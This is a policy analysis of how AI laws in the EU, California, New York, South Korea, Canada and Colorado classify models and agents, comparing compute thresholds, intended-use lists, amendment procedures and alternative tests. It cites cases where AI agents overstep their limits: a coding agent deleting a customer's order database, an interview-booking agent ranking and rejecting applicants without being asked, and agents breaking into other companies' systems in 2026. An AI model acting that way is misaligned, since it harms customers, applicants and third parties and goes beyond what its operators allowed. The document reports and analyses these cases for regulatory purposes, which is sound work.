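Training compute has practical advantages as a legal test. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, so it can find out early whether a law applies. A compute test also avoids the main weakness of an intended-purpose test, which is that the result depends on how the company describes its product. For several years, the models trained with the most compute were usually the most capable.

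Compute and capability are much less closely linked than they were. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's data on how well its models predict text. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. That makes it comparable with California's threshold, which also counts such training.

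Kaplan gave an upper limit and not a figure for each model. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov offers a guess for the Opus 4 models, a series of large Claude models: about 450 billion active parameters (the numbers in the model that take part in processing each fragment of text), trained on about 60 fragments per parameter. That comes to 27 trillion fragments. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per fragment, so the total is

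6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 operations.

This is an outsider's estimate, but it is consistent with Kaplan's statement. A model of that size would be more than seven times the EU's threshold but below those of South Korea, California and New York. The table compares it with a smaller and a larger model.

| Rule | Threshold | 5 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
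| EU, general-purpose model | About 10^23, as a guide | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 | Only if the Commission designates it or it has high-impact capabilities | Presumed | Presumed |
| South Korea, safety duties | At least 10^26, with further conditions | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it meets the other conditions |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
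| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the developer is large enough |
| Canada, 2023 draft | None | Covered if part of a general-purpose system | Same | Same |
| Colorado | None | No rules for models | No rules for models | No rules for models |

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the Korean, Californian and New York compute thresholds. The EU presumes that those trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. A Claude model below that level could still be classified as posing systemic risk if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, because the EU's legal test is capability and compute is only evidence of it.

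Nesov points out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If so, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer under California's SB 53 and must publish a framework. But SB 53 requires a pre-release report only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release a very capable Claude model below the threshold without a report. This is one reason some people propose regulating companies instead of models.

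More efficient training makes the problem worse over time. Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 gave developers about three times as much capability-relevant training for the same compute. With such a gain, a developer could use 10^26 operations to match a model that once took 3 × 10^26. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the newer model would fall just outside the law despite being equally capable.

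Developers can also get some of a large model's abilities at a fraction of the compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 therefore also covered certain models distilled from a frontier model.

A training-compute threshold also leaves out whatever happens after training. An agent may perform better because its maker gives it a browser, lets it work for two days instead of two minutes, or runs twenty copies at once, but none of this adds to the compute used in training. Two agents built on the same model have the same training compute even if one can only read a calendar and the other controls a company's servers.

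The threshold can also be too strict. The EU's tier is meant for the most advanced models, but lawmakers agreed on 10^25 operations in 2023, when that was a frontier figure. A provider whose unremarkable model exceeds it today has to notify the Commission and argue for an exception. This is less serious than missing a dangerous model, and the Commission can amend the threshold.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges the opposite problem in its findings, which say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation. Kaplan's figures suggest that part of this problem arose sooner than the drafters expected, since even some frontier models fall below the threshold.

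Compute is therefore better used to decide which models to examine than to settle which are dangerous. The EU takes roughly this approach, because a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute. California's threshold allows neither. But before the Commission can designate a small model, it has to learn that the model is unusually capable, and it may learn this only after the model is on sale.

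### Harm that neither track covers

Suppose a small company sells a coding agent built on another company's open-source model, which took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The agent misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's order database. The customer loses a month of business.

In the EU, the agent is not high-risk because it has no listed use. The model falls below the systemic-risk compute threshold, and because it is open-source, its provider does not have to write the documentation that would explain its limits to the agent's maker. The bans and some transparency duties still apply, but nobody has to test whether the agent can safely be given access to a database. The safety duties in California, New York and South Korea do not cover the model, and Colorado's law does not apply because no one made a consequential decision. The customer has to rely on the contract and ordinary liability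 law.

If the agent's maker switched to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that model's provider would have to assess systemic risk in the EU and, if the provider is large enough, catastrophic risk in California. Losing one database would not count as either risk. The four risks in the Code do not include unreliable work, and a month of lost orders would fall far short of California's $1 billion damage threshold.

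The result might be different if the same fault affected many customers at once. If ten thousand agents all deleted databases after the same model update, the harm could spread at scale through products built on the model. That fits the EU's definition of systemic risk. Signatories to the Code are supposed to look for risks beyond the four it specifies, so a careful provider might identify this one. But that judgement is largely left to the provider, and the harm is easier to recognise after the update than before.

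The rules for general-purpose models also do not protect the fifty applicants the interview-booking agent turned away, because unfair treatment by one employer is not a systemic risk. Only Canada's draft would have required the provider of a general-purpose agent to look for such ordinary harms even if the agent had no listed use and did not run on an exceptionally powerful model.

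## How the categories change after a law is passed

A list of high-risk uses can include only those its drafters know about. If agents later cause harm in some other way, a government has to change the list, and how quickly it can do so depends on the law's amendment procedure. The EU's procedure is the most detailed of the four, and the European Commission has completed its first review.

### The EU procedure

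*Article 112*, as published online by the European Commission, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III needs amending. The Commission sends its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.

If the Commission finds a gap, it can add or modify a use by delegated act, a change it makes itself under a power granted by the legislators. *Article 7*, in the edition of the Act maintained by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires that providers intend the systems for use in one of the eight existing areas and that the systems pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the systems already listed.

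The Commission must weigh eleven criteria when it compares the risks. Several apply well to agents, such as how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily someone can reverse the result. Others include whether the people affected can opt out and whether other EU laws already address the risk.

Once the Commission decides to add an entry, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. A new entry could therefore take effect within about half a year of the Commission's decision, not counting the time needed to prepare it. The European Union restated this procedure in its July 2026 amendments.

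The Commission cannot add a ninth area in this way. The EU treaties let legislators delegate only changes to a law's "non-essential elements", and the areas of life a law covers are hard to describe as non-essential. The Commission must review the areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. It can propose a new area sooner, but Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it as legislation.

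If landlords started using agents to choose tenants, the Commission could probably add tenant selection to the high-risk list by delegated act, because housing is arguably an essential service, which is one of the eight areas. But if coding agents kept deleting online shops' order databases, the EU would need new legislation to make them high-risk. Maintaining a shop's software doesn't fall under any of the eight areas, and lost business may not count as harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

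The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The 2026 amendments took about eight months, from 19 November 2025 to 27 July 2026, and included the bans on nudification apps and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Legislators can therefore act fairly quickly, at least when the harm is flagrant and an amending bill is already before them.

Adding uses to the high-risk list would not help with an interview-booking agent that ranks applicants without being told to. Ranking applicants is already listed, but whether the agent is covered depends on what its provider intended. Article 7 of the EU AI Act keeps that intent test for new entries, so they would have the same weakness.

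### The first yearly review

The European Commission completed its first review on 20 May 2026, more than nine months after the Act's first anniversary. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) proposes no change to Annex III.

The Commission asked the member states for their views and held a public consultation, which drew 547 responses. About a fifth of the respondents wanted to extend the list or questioned whether it needed new areas. Many member states saw no need for changes, and they generally thought it was too early to make any because the high-risk rules did not apply yet.

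The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that draws mostly on media coverage. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the total, and a third of those, or roughly 380, probably belonged to one of the eight areas. Many of these matched a listed use, such as scanning CVs, but a "considerable number" did not clearly match any. Political disinformation was a common example.

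The Commission decided to monitor several uses without listing them:

- companion and mental-health chatbots
- tenant screening, and eligibility for private services such as telecoms
- insurance other than life and health
- debt collection
- infrastructure systems that are not safety components

It conceded that most self-help chatbots fit none of the current entries, but first wants to see how well the Act's bans and disclosure duties deal with them. The Commission probably could not add these chatbots by delegated act anyway, because none of the eight areas is health as such.

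One member state suggested considering a ban on systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough, though it will monitor this too. Such a ban would probably have missed the break-ins of 2026, because the AI companies did not intend their agents to attack real businesses.

The report does not discuss agents, perhaps because its evidence comes from a time when few people used them. The incidents it covers end on 31 May 2025, and the member states gave their views at about the same time.

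The Commission has a fair argument for waiting, because it is hard to show that a list is too narrow before anyone has applied it. But postponing the rules also delays that evidence. The next assessment is due in 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published it as of early December. Neither that review nor the 2027 one can draw on a full year of experience with the high-risk rules. When the Commission reviews the eight areas in August 2028, the Annex III rules will have applied for only eight months, and the next scheduled review of the areas is in 2032.

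The date when the Commission may first amend the list is also unclear. Its power formally runs for five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission says the Act's rules can be revised even before the high-risk duties apply. But Article 7 is in the part of the Act that the 2026 amendments postponed, and the Future of Life Institute says the article first takes effect for Annex III on 2 December 2027. If that date is right, the Commission could not have added a use in 2026, even if its review had found a strong case for one.

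### What regulators learn between reviews

Once the high-risk rules apply, the Commission should have better evidence than media coverage. Providers of high-risk systems must carry out post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform in use. Their technical documentation must include a plan for this monitoring. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a voluntary template. If it publishes on that date, providers would have three months before the Annex III rules start.

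Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but 10 if someone has died and two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. National authorities must then take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately.

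Both duties bind only the providers of high-risk systems, so authorities will learn most about the uses they have already listed. This limit is consistent with the rest of the Act, which is designed to spare low-risk products, such as spell-checkers, from burdens like running a monitoring programme.

Suppose a purpose-built ranking tool rejects every applicant over 55. Its provider has to monitor the tool and may have to report a breach of discrimination law. If a general assistant does the same at a company that ignores the maker's ban on using it for hiring, the maker has no duty to look for or report the problem. The applicants probably don't know that software compared them, so the case is unlikely to reach a newspaper or the OECD's database. A system exempt under the Article 6(3) filter still appears in the EU's register, but a general assistant with no listed use does not.

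The reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments postponed the classification rules but not Article 73. But those rules do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so the duty binds almost no one before then. The European Commission published draft guidance on the duty in September 2025, after the deadline for the final version (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in July 2026 that the final version had still not appeared.

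The rules for general-purpose models partly fill this gap, because providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents whatever people use the model for. The Commission published a separate template for these reports in November 2025. Through these reports, the AI Office can learn of an agent that breaks into another company's systems, but not of sixty badly sorted CVs. Even then, the model's maker has to file the report, which OpenAI failed to do after the RubyGems incident.

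The AI Office's new role in supervising systems should help a little. The Office also develops the method for the yearly reviews, so the incident reports it receives will go directly to people who assess whether the list needs changing.

### Amendment powers elsewhere

South Korea's government can add an area by presidential decree, without a vote in the National Assembly. The new area must significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights, but it does not have to resemble the existing ten. The government could add an area for agents that control computer networks if it could show such an effect. So far, the ministry has used its discretion mainly to narrow the category through its guideline.

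Under Canada's 2023 amendments to AIDA, the cabinet could have changed the seven classes by regulation. It would have had to weigh the severity and extent of the potential harm, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already covered the use adequately. The cabinet would have had more freedom than the European Commission, because these were factors to consider and not conditions to meet. It could, for example, have created a class for agents that spend their users' money.

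Colorado's list of fields is in the statute, so adding a field would take another bill. The attorney general's rules can clarify the existing tests, such as what counts as material influence, but such rules would not bring a coding agent under a law about decisions that affect people. However, the legislature meets every year and replaced its first AI statute two years after passing it.

| Law | What the government can add without new legislation | Main limit |
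|---|---|---|
| EU | A use, by delegated act | Must be in an existing area and at least as risky as listed uses; Parliament or the Council can block it |
| South Korea | An area, by presidential decree | Must significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights |
| Canada, 2023 draft | A class, by regulation | Cabinet must weigh set factors |
| Colorado, 2026 statute | Nothing | Attorney general can only clarify existing tests |

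### Postponement in the EU

The EU attributes its delay to late technical standards, late guidance and slow progress in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. It also says compliance had become a heavier burden than it expected.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the Annex III duties begin six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the start at 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the original date of 2 August 2026. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

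### Repeal in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 Act faced opposition almost from the start. Critics said its duties would stifle innovation, according to *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's effective date from February to June 2026. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the Act became a prime target for the Trump administration, and a federal executive order singled it out as an example of excessive state regulation.

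xAI's lawsuit added to this pressure. The company and the state's attorney general jointly requested the order that suspended enforcement, which the court granted on 27 April 2026, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. Because both sides wanted the order, it does not show that the court thought the Act unlawful. The governor signed the replacement seventeen days later.

The lawsuit may have sped up the repeal, but the earlier postponement suggests that legislators already had doubts. The new statute removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination that xAI had mainly attacked. According to the National Law Review, this made many of the company's claims moot.

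Legislators in the EU and Colorado had no evidence of how the high-risk duties worked in practice, because companies did not yet have to comply with them.

### From proposal to application

The table sets the main legal dates beside the release of well-known chatbots and agents.

| Date | Law | Products |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
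| May 2024 | Colorado adopts its first AI statute | |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | |
| October 2024 | | Anthropic releases a test version of Claude that can operate a computer |
| January 2025 | Canada's AIDA dies | OpenAI releases Operator, an agent that uses a web browser |
| July 2025 | | OpenAI adds an agent to ChatGPT |
| January 2026 | South Korea's Act takes effect | |
| May 2026 | First review of Annex III; Colorado replaces its statute | |
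| July 2026 | EU postpones its high-risk duties | |
| December 2027 | Annex III duties begin | |
| August 2028 | Annex I duties begin; review of the eight areas due | |

The Annex III duties will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. By then, ChatGPT will have been out for five years and Operator for nearly three. The EU adopted the Annex III list in June 2024, four months before Anthropic released a version of Claude that can operate a computer.

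The scheduled reviews are also infrequent given how quickly the products change. The Commission will review the eight areas in 2028 and again in 2032. Less than four years passed between the first release of ChatGPT, which could only answer in text, and July 2026, when agents broke into other companies' systems.

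## The case for and against classifying by use

If a list of uses falls far behind the products, legislators could amend it more often or classify systems by something other than use. Whether the second would be an improvement depends on why legislators chose use and how well their reasons hold for general-purpose assistants and agents.

### Why legislators chose use

The same software can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups by the non-profit appliedAI Institute, gives examples. A shift-planning program may be low-risk if it uses a shop's expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. Software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine. The code might be almost identical in each case, so an inspector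 who looked only at the code could not tell which use was high-risk.

Legislators also wanted duties to be proportionate. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes how legislators weighed the harm a system might do against the legitimate purposes it serves, and then the benefit of regulating it against the burden on companies and authorities. They left most systems alone because the burden would outweigh the benefit.

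A 2021 study for the European Commission, cited by the appliedAI Institute, estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one high-risk product. The median German AI startup had raised €1.4 million to €2.4 million in total, depending on its risk class. Compliance for one product could therefore cost such a startup 9% to 22% of all the money it had raised, which would be hard to justify for a low-risk product such as a spam filter.

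The last premise is that whoever uses a system knows its context best. A hospital knows which patients its software will assess and what its nurses do with the results, while the company that wrote the software may know neither. This is a reason to give deployers duties of their own, such as supervising the system.

Lists of uses also stay current longer than lists of technologies. Employers will still be hiring people when today's language models are obsolete, and the EU's entry on recruitment covers both simple statistical models and agents. Nannini and colleagues think legislators defined AI systems by function to avoid rewriting the definition as designs changed.

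These are good reasons for a law to consider use, but they do not show that a provider should determine the use before release. If harm depends on context, the best time to assess it is when somebody is using the system. The EU assesses it earlier because product safety law tries to prevent harm, and a later check would not protect applicants the system had already rejected. But an early check works only if the provider can know the use in advance, the use stays much the same afterwards, and somebody controls it.

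### How the premises hold up

All three conditions usually hold for a program that only screens CVs. Its provider sells it for screening, employers have little reason to use it for anything else, and an employer can switch it off.

A general office assistant only partly meets the conditions for classifying by use. Its provider can predict that some customers will use it to rank job applicants, but not which customers or how often. The use can also change from one prompt to the next. However, the customer still controls what to ask, and the provider controls what the assistant will refuse to do.

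With an agent, even the customer may not know the use in advance, because the agent chooses some of the steps. The customer also has less control over the agent's actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that two of the five browser agents gave users no way to take part once a task had started. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously had none.

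Agents also make it less reliable to assume that deployers know the context. Staufer and colleagues describe a service from the software company HubSpot that lets businesses build their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting where customers will use their agents, and customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. A deployer that knows what task it assigned may still not know how the agent carried it out.

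The premise that harm depends on context still holds, and agents arguably strengthen it, because an agent's tools and permissions are part of its context. There are extreme exceptions, such as a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, which is dangerous whatever its provider sells it for. These exceptions are a good reason to have separate rules for models.

The principle of proportionality also still applies, but use becomes a poorer measure of risk for agents. An agent that badly handles a task as modest as tidying up a customer database can shut a company down for a month. The case for use lists is therefore still strong for software with one purpose. For a general assistant, it supports rules that apply when a customer chooses a listed use, and for an agent, it supports considering use together with what the agent can do.

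### How often classification gives a clear answer

Several studies have tried to classify real systems under the EU Act. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) worked with experts in law and computer science to assess a list of German AI products and projects against the Commission's first draft, from April 2021. They found that the draft would regulate about 30% of the systems, but they often could not tell whether some provisions applied. They warned that their list was not representative.

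In March 2023, appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* applied the drafts then under negotiation to 106 systems used in companies. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. The other 40% were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been between 18% and 58%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The 106 systems became the first batch in the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which later grew to 641 systems. According to the institute's notes on the data, the 2023 analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) filter, and most of the systems came from industry. The institute also attributes the unclear results partly to a lack of detail about some systems, so some of the 40% reflects incomplete descriptions rather than vague law.

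The appliedAI Institute's 2026 study used the final text of the Act. It covered 628 startups and 2,451 uses of their products, which the researchers collected from company websites. Five language models voted on each use, and two human reviewers checked the results. The reviewers could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, they classified 25.4% as high-risk, 26.3% as subject only to transparency duties and 48.3% as low-risk. The table gives these shares as percentages of all 628 startups, so they can be compared with the 2023 figures.

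| Study | Sample | High-risk | Not high-risk | Unclear | Possible high-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 systems | 18% | 42% | 40% | 18% to 58% |
| appliedAI Institute, 2026 | 628 startups | 23% | 66% | 11% | 23% to 34% |

The final text probably settled some questions, but the samples differ too much for the drop from 40% to 11% to show how much clearer the law became. Industrial systems raise difficult questions about safety components, while a startup's website usually presents its product as having a definite purpose.

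The appliedAI Institute's comparison of its results with the Commission's estimate, that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, is misleading. The institute concludes that the estimate was too low, but it counted each startup by its riskiest application, while the Commission estimated a share of all applications. The startups had about four uses each. If each use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of startups would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25). The real share of high-risk uses is probably higher than 7%, because a startup's products tend to resemble each other, but the institute's figure for startups is still compatible with the Commission's estimate. The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) filter, which would exempt some of the systems it counted as high-risk.

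The models' vote matched the reviewers' final answer for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. Of the 58 mismatches, 49 were low-risk startups that the models classified as high-risk. The models missed none that the reviewers considered high-risk. This is encouraging for using a model as a first check, but the reviewers saw each machine label before they decided, which may have influenced them.

The accuracy figure also excludes the 69 startups that nobody could classify, which are the most interesting cases for general-purpose products. One sells software that analyses batteries. The software might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure, but the startup's website did not show where customers use it. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025. Today's models would probably apply the Act better, but they would still lack any fact that the company had not published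 or that depended on a future customer.

Companies have to classify their own systems, and they know more about them than outside researchers do. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff to classify their systems using an online questionnaire. The researchers watched 11 of them, and of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether other product safety laws required an independent assessment, a question that has little to do with general-purpose AI.

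In the observed sessions, employees answered confidently when their system had a clear purpose and context, but often struggled when it had a broad range of functions or was still under development. Some also misclassified their systems because they considered how someone might misuse them instead of their intended purpose. Readers of paragraph 12 have trouble with the same distinction.

Schnitzer and colleagues measured confidence and difficulty, not accuracy, so an employee who found the questions easy may still have reached the wrong answer. All the participants worked for one industrial company and had explanations and examples to consult, so the results may understate how hard a small firm would find the task.

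Small firms often turn to free online tools for help with the EU AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 of these tools, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The study ran six scenarios through the eight tools that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The reports often used uncertain or conditional language, and many did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, so a company could learn that its system was high-risk without learning which duties it had.

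The six scenarios were deliberately straightforward, and included a CV-screening system, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter. None involved an agent that might start screening CVs on its own. The results are evidence that the tools are poor, but weaker evidence about the Act, since a lawyer could have classified most of these systems in a few minutes. A company that used one of the tools to classify a general assistant would probably get even less help.

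### What agent makers disclose

A customer or authority needs to know how an agent behaves to check the provider's classification of it. Staufer and colleagues looked for this information in public documents up to 31 December 2025. They sought 45 facts about each of the 30 agents, including eight about safety, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%).

Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself and not just its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Companies had published task performance scores for more agents, nine in all.

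Gaps in public documents do not prove that companies skipped the tests. Some may share results with business customers under confidentiality agreements, and only four companies sent substantive comments when the researchers asked them to check their entries. The researchers did not test the agents themselves, and they left out agents built for one field, so the index does not show whether the makers of specialised recruitment agents disclose more. The findings may also be out of date, because these products can change a lot in a year.

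Outsiders trying to classify an agent often have only the provider's description to go on. Providers advertised 11 of the 30 agents as able to automate work across business functions such as human resources, sales and IT. An employer that buys one may learn that it handles "HR workflows" but not whether anyone has tested how it compares applicants.

### What people bring to chatbots

How much this matters depends partly on how often people use general products in the listed fields. Anthropic sampled one million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these (6%), people asked what they should do in their own lives. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, 27% of those requests concerned health, 26% careers and 11% personal finance. These three subjects made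 up about 24,000 conversations, just under 4% of the filtered sample.

Almost none of those conversations would count as a listed use. Asking Claude whether to accept a job offer is not recruitment, and asking whether to take out a loan is not credit scoring. The study excluded purely factual questions, such as those about a drug's side effects, so it undercounts how often people bring up these subjects. It shows that people rely on a chatbot for important choices in fields where the laws regulate mainly what organisations do to people.

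The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a summary of a 2025 study, reports that tutoring accounted for about 10% of messages, which would be some 250 million a day. In education, similarly, a chatbot performs a listed use when it marks a teenager's exam for a school but not when it explains algebra to the teenager at home, though the messages may look much alike.

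Anthropic analyzed about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 for Stanford. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that, among conversations with a task someone could act on, 56% were consequential or high-stakes, including 12% that were high-stakes. In legal and financial guidance, nearly a quarter were high-stakes. "High-stakes" meant that the work could have serious professional, legal, financial or personal consequences, which is much broader than any statutory list.

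None of these figures measures how many employers rank applicants with a general chatbot. The Stanford analysis excluded Anthropic's business customers, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes enterprise accounts. The data would therefore include an office manager with a personal subscription but miss a large recruitment department. Even with data from those accounts, a researcher might not recognise the use. A co-author of the ChatGPT study writes on the blog forklightning that classifying messages is "an art rather than a science", because the context behind a question is rarely visible.

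Listed uses are probably a small share of what people do with general assistants, which supports the software industry's complaint that treating the whole product as high-risk would be disproportionate. But if even one ChatGPT message in ten thousand helped decide whom to hire or lend to, that would be 250,000 messages a day.

### The criticism of "artifact-centric" rules

Gardhouse and colleagues criticize both of the EU Act's main tests as "artifact-centric", because they classify a system by its intended purpose and a model by its training compute before either reaches the people it may harm. They also point out that an agent's tools often come from outside companies, which are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act.

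One proposal is to regulate the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what agents do, drawing on laws that already govern those surroundings, such as contract, tort and financial regulation. Authorities would also observe how agents behave in use, rather than rely only on reports written before release.

This account of what the Act misses is convincing, but it does not yet offer a replacement. Gardhouse and colleagues leave the details of these other laws to future work, and a provider that wants to sell an agent next month needs a test it can apply now. That test must also be hard to manipulate. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that measure their own risk choose methods or features that put their systems in a lower category. Under the present rules, a company can get a lower category by rewriting its marketing material. The proposed alternatives differ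 in how much a company would have to change to get the same result.

### Autonomy

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) asked the Commission in July 2026 to consider a system's autonomy when deciding whether it is high-risk. DIHK would distinguish between several types of system, including autonomous decision-making systems, assistive systems and ordinary algorithms. It argues that nobody can define every use in advance, particularly because AI systems may adapt after release.

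A test of autonomy has some merit. When an agent acts without asking for approval, no person has a chance to catch its mistakes, so the same error is more likely to cause harm. The test would also apply to an agent that deletes a database, which no list of uses covers.

A system's autonomy is not a very good predictor of the harm it can do. One system in Schnitzer and colleagues' study fully automates heating and ventilation in buildings, and its mistakes would mostly make people uncomfortable. A tool that only suggests a shortlist has very little autonomy but can keep fifty people from getting an interview. DIHK's proposal to generally keep assistive tools under "meaningful human oversight" out of the high-risk category would therefore exempt many ranking tools. A company could also make its product appear less autonomous by adding an "approve" button that users click without reviewing the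 output.

A single product's autonomy can also vary. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale, from a user who directs every step to one who only watches. ChatGPT Agent ranges from the first level to the fourth in a single chat window. Business platforms typically let a person design an agent at the lower levels and then run it at the higher ones, where a new email can trigger it without anyone's involvement. If a law classified each product by its highest level, it would cover nearly every modern assistant. The alternative is to classify each task separately, which nobody can do before release.

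None of the four laws classifies systems by autonomy. DIHK wants the EU guidelines to do so, but guidelines can only interpret Article 6 of the AI Act, so a real autonomy test would probably require an amendment.

### Tools and permissions

A law could classify agents by what they can change rather than by how freely they act. Nannini and colleagues sort agents by their field, their external actions and the people they affect, but only the field plays much part in Annex III. A law that gave more weight to actions might require testing and logging for any agent that can move money, delete records or alter live software, whatever its provider calls it.

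A legal test based on an agent's permissions has several advantages. Permissions are recorded in the system's settings, so an inspector can check them without guessing at anyone's intentions. Granting a new permission happens at a definite time, so it could trigger a new assessment, whereas a gradual change of purpose is hard to date. A company that wanted to escape the high-risk category would have to remove the dangerous permission, which would make the agent safer.

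But some permissions are too broad to show much about how an agent will be used. An agent that can operate a browser can order groceries or apply for a mortgage, and one that can send email can send personal greetings or job rejections. Customers can also add tools after release. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The provider may not know what a customer has connected, and a small company is unlikely to carry out a formal assessment each time it connects a new tool.

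A permission test would also miss harm that needs no special access, such as harm from an assistant that ranks job applicants just by reading their CVs. The test would therefore be a useful addition to a list of uses for agents that act on money, records or machinery, but it would not adequately replace the list for decisions about people. A legal requirement for providers to keep the most dangerous permissions separate and switched off by default would reduce the burden on small customers.

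### Model capability

Rules based on what a model can do have the advantage of applying before anyone has found a use for it. They can also be efficient. Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an authority that understood those models well would know something about almost every agent. As with training compute, the classification does not depend on how a company describes its product.

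A model's ability in a test is only loosely related to how an agent built on it will behave. Staufer and colleagues note that planning, tools, memory and policies also affect safety. Gardhouse and colleagues add that agents' performance is "jagged", meaning an agent may match a person at one task and fail badly at a similar one. A capable model may therefore be safe in most products, and a weaker one may wreck a database because it can't do the task properly.

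Testing models' capabilities also takes scarce specialists. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work. METR, a private organisation that tests frontier models almost entirely for risks from agents, employed 30 people and paid some of its engineers more than three times the AI Office's top salary for senior technical roles.

### The company behind the model

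Gardhouse and colleagues see California's and New York's focus on large developers as a move away from classifying artifacts. A company is easier to identify than a use, and it stays the same when its products change every few weeks. It can also be held responsible for agents that it runs only internally. Large developers can afford specialists, so the compliance burden is easier to justify.

Laws limited to the largest developers can miss capable agents from smaller companies. They may also bind the companies that already disclose the most, while leaving out those that build agents on other companies' models and publish almost nothing. In the index, the most thorough safety reporting came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, and Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields. Lowering the size threshold would cover more of the companies now left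 out, but would also burden startups whose products do little harm.

### Actual effect on people

The most radical alternative is to stop classifying technology and consider only what happened to the person. An employer that rejects an applicant because of her age does her the same wrong whether an AI agent, a spreadsheet or a manager made the choice. Discrimination law already works this way. Colorado's 2026 statute partly follows this approach because its test depends on whether a tool influenced the outcome, but it applies only if the employer used automated technology.

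An effect test handles an agent's unplanned steps better than the other tests do. If an agent that was supposed to book interviews scores the applicants instead, the employer is responsible for any unfair rejections, regardless of what the provider intended, how much compute the model took to train or which permissions the agent had. Companies would also find this test hard to manipulate, because they could reliably avoid liability only by preventing the harm.

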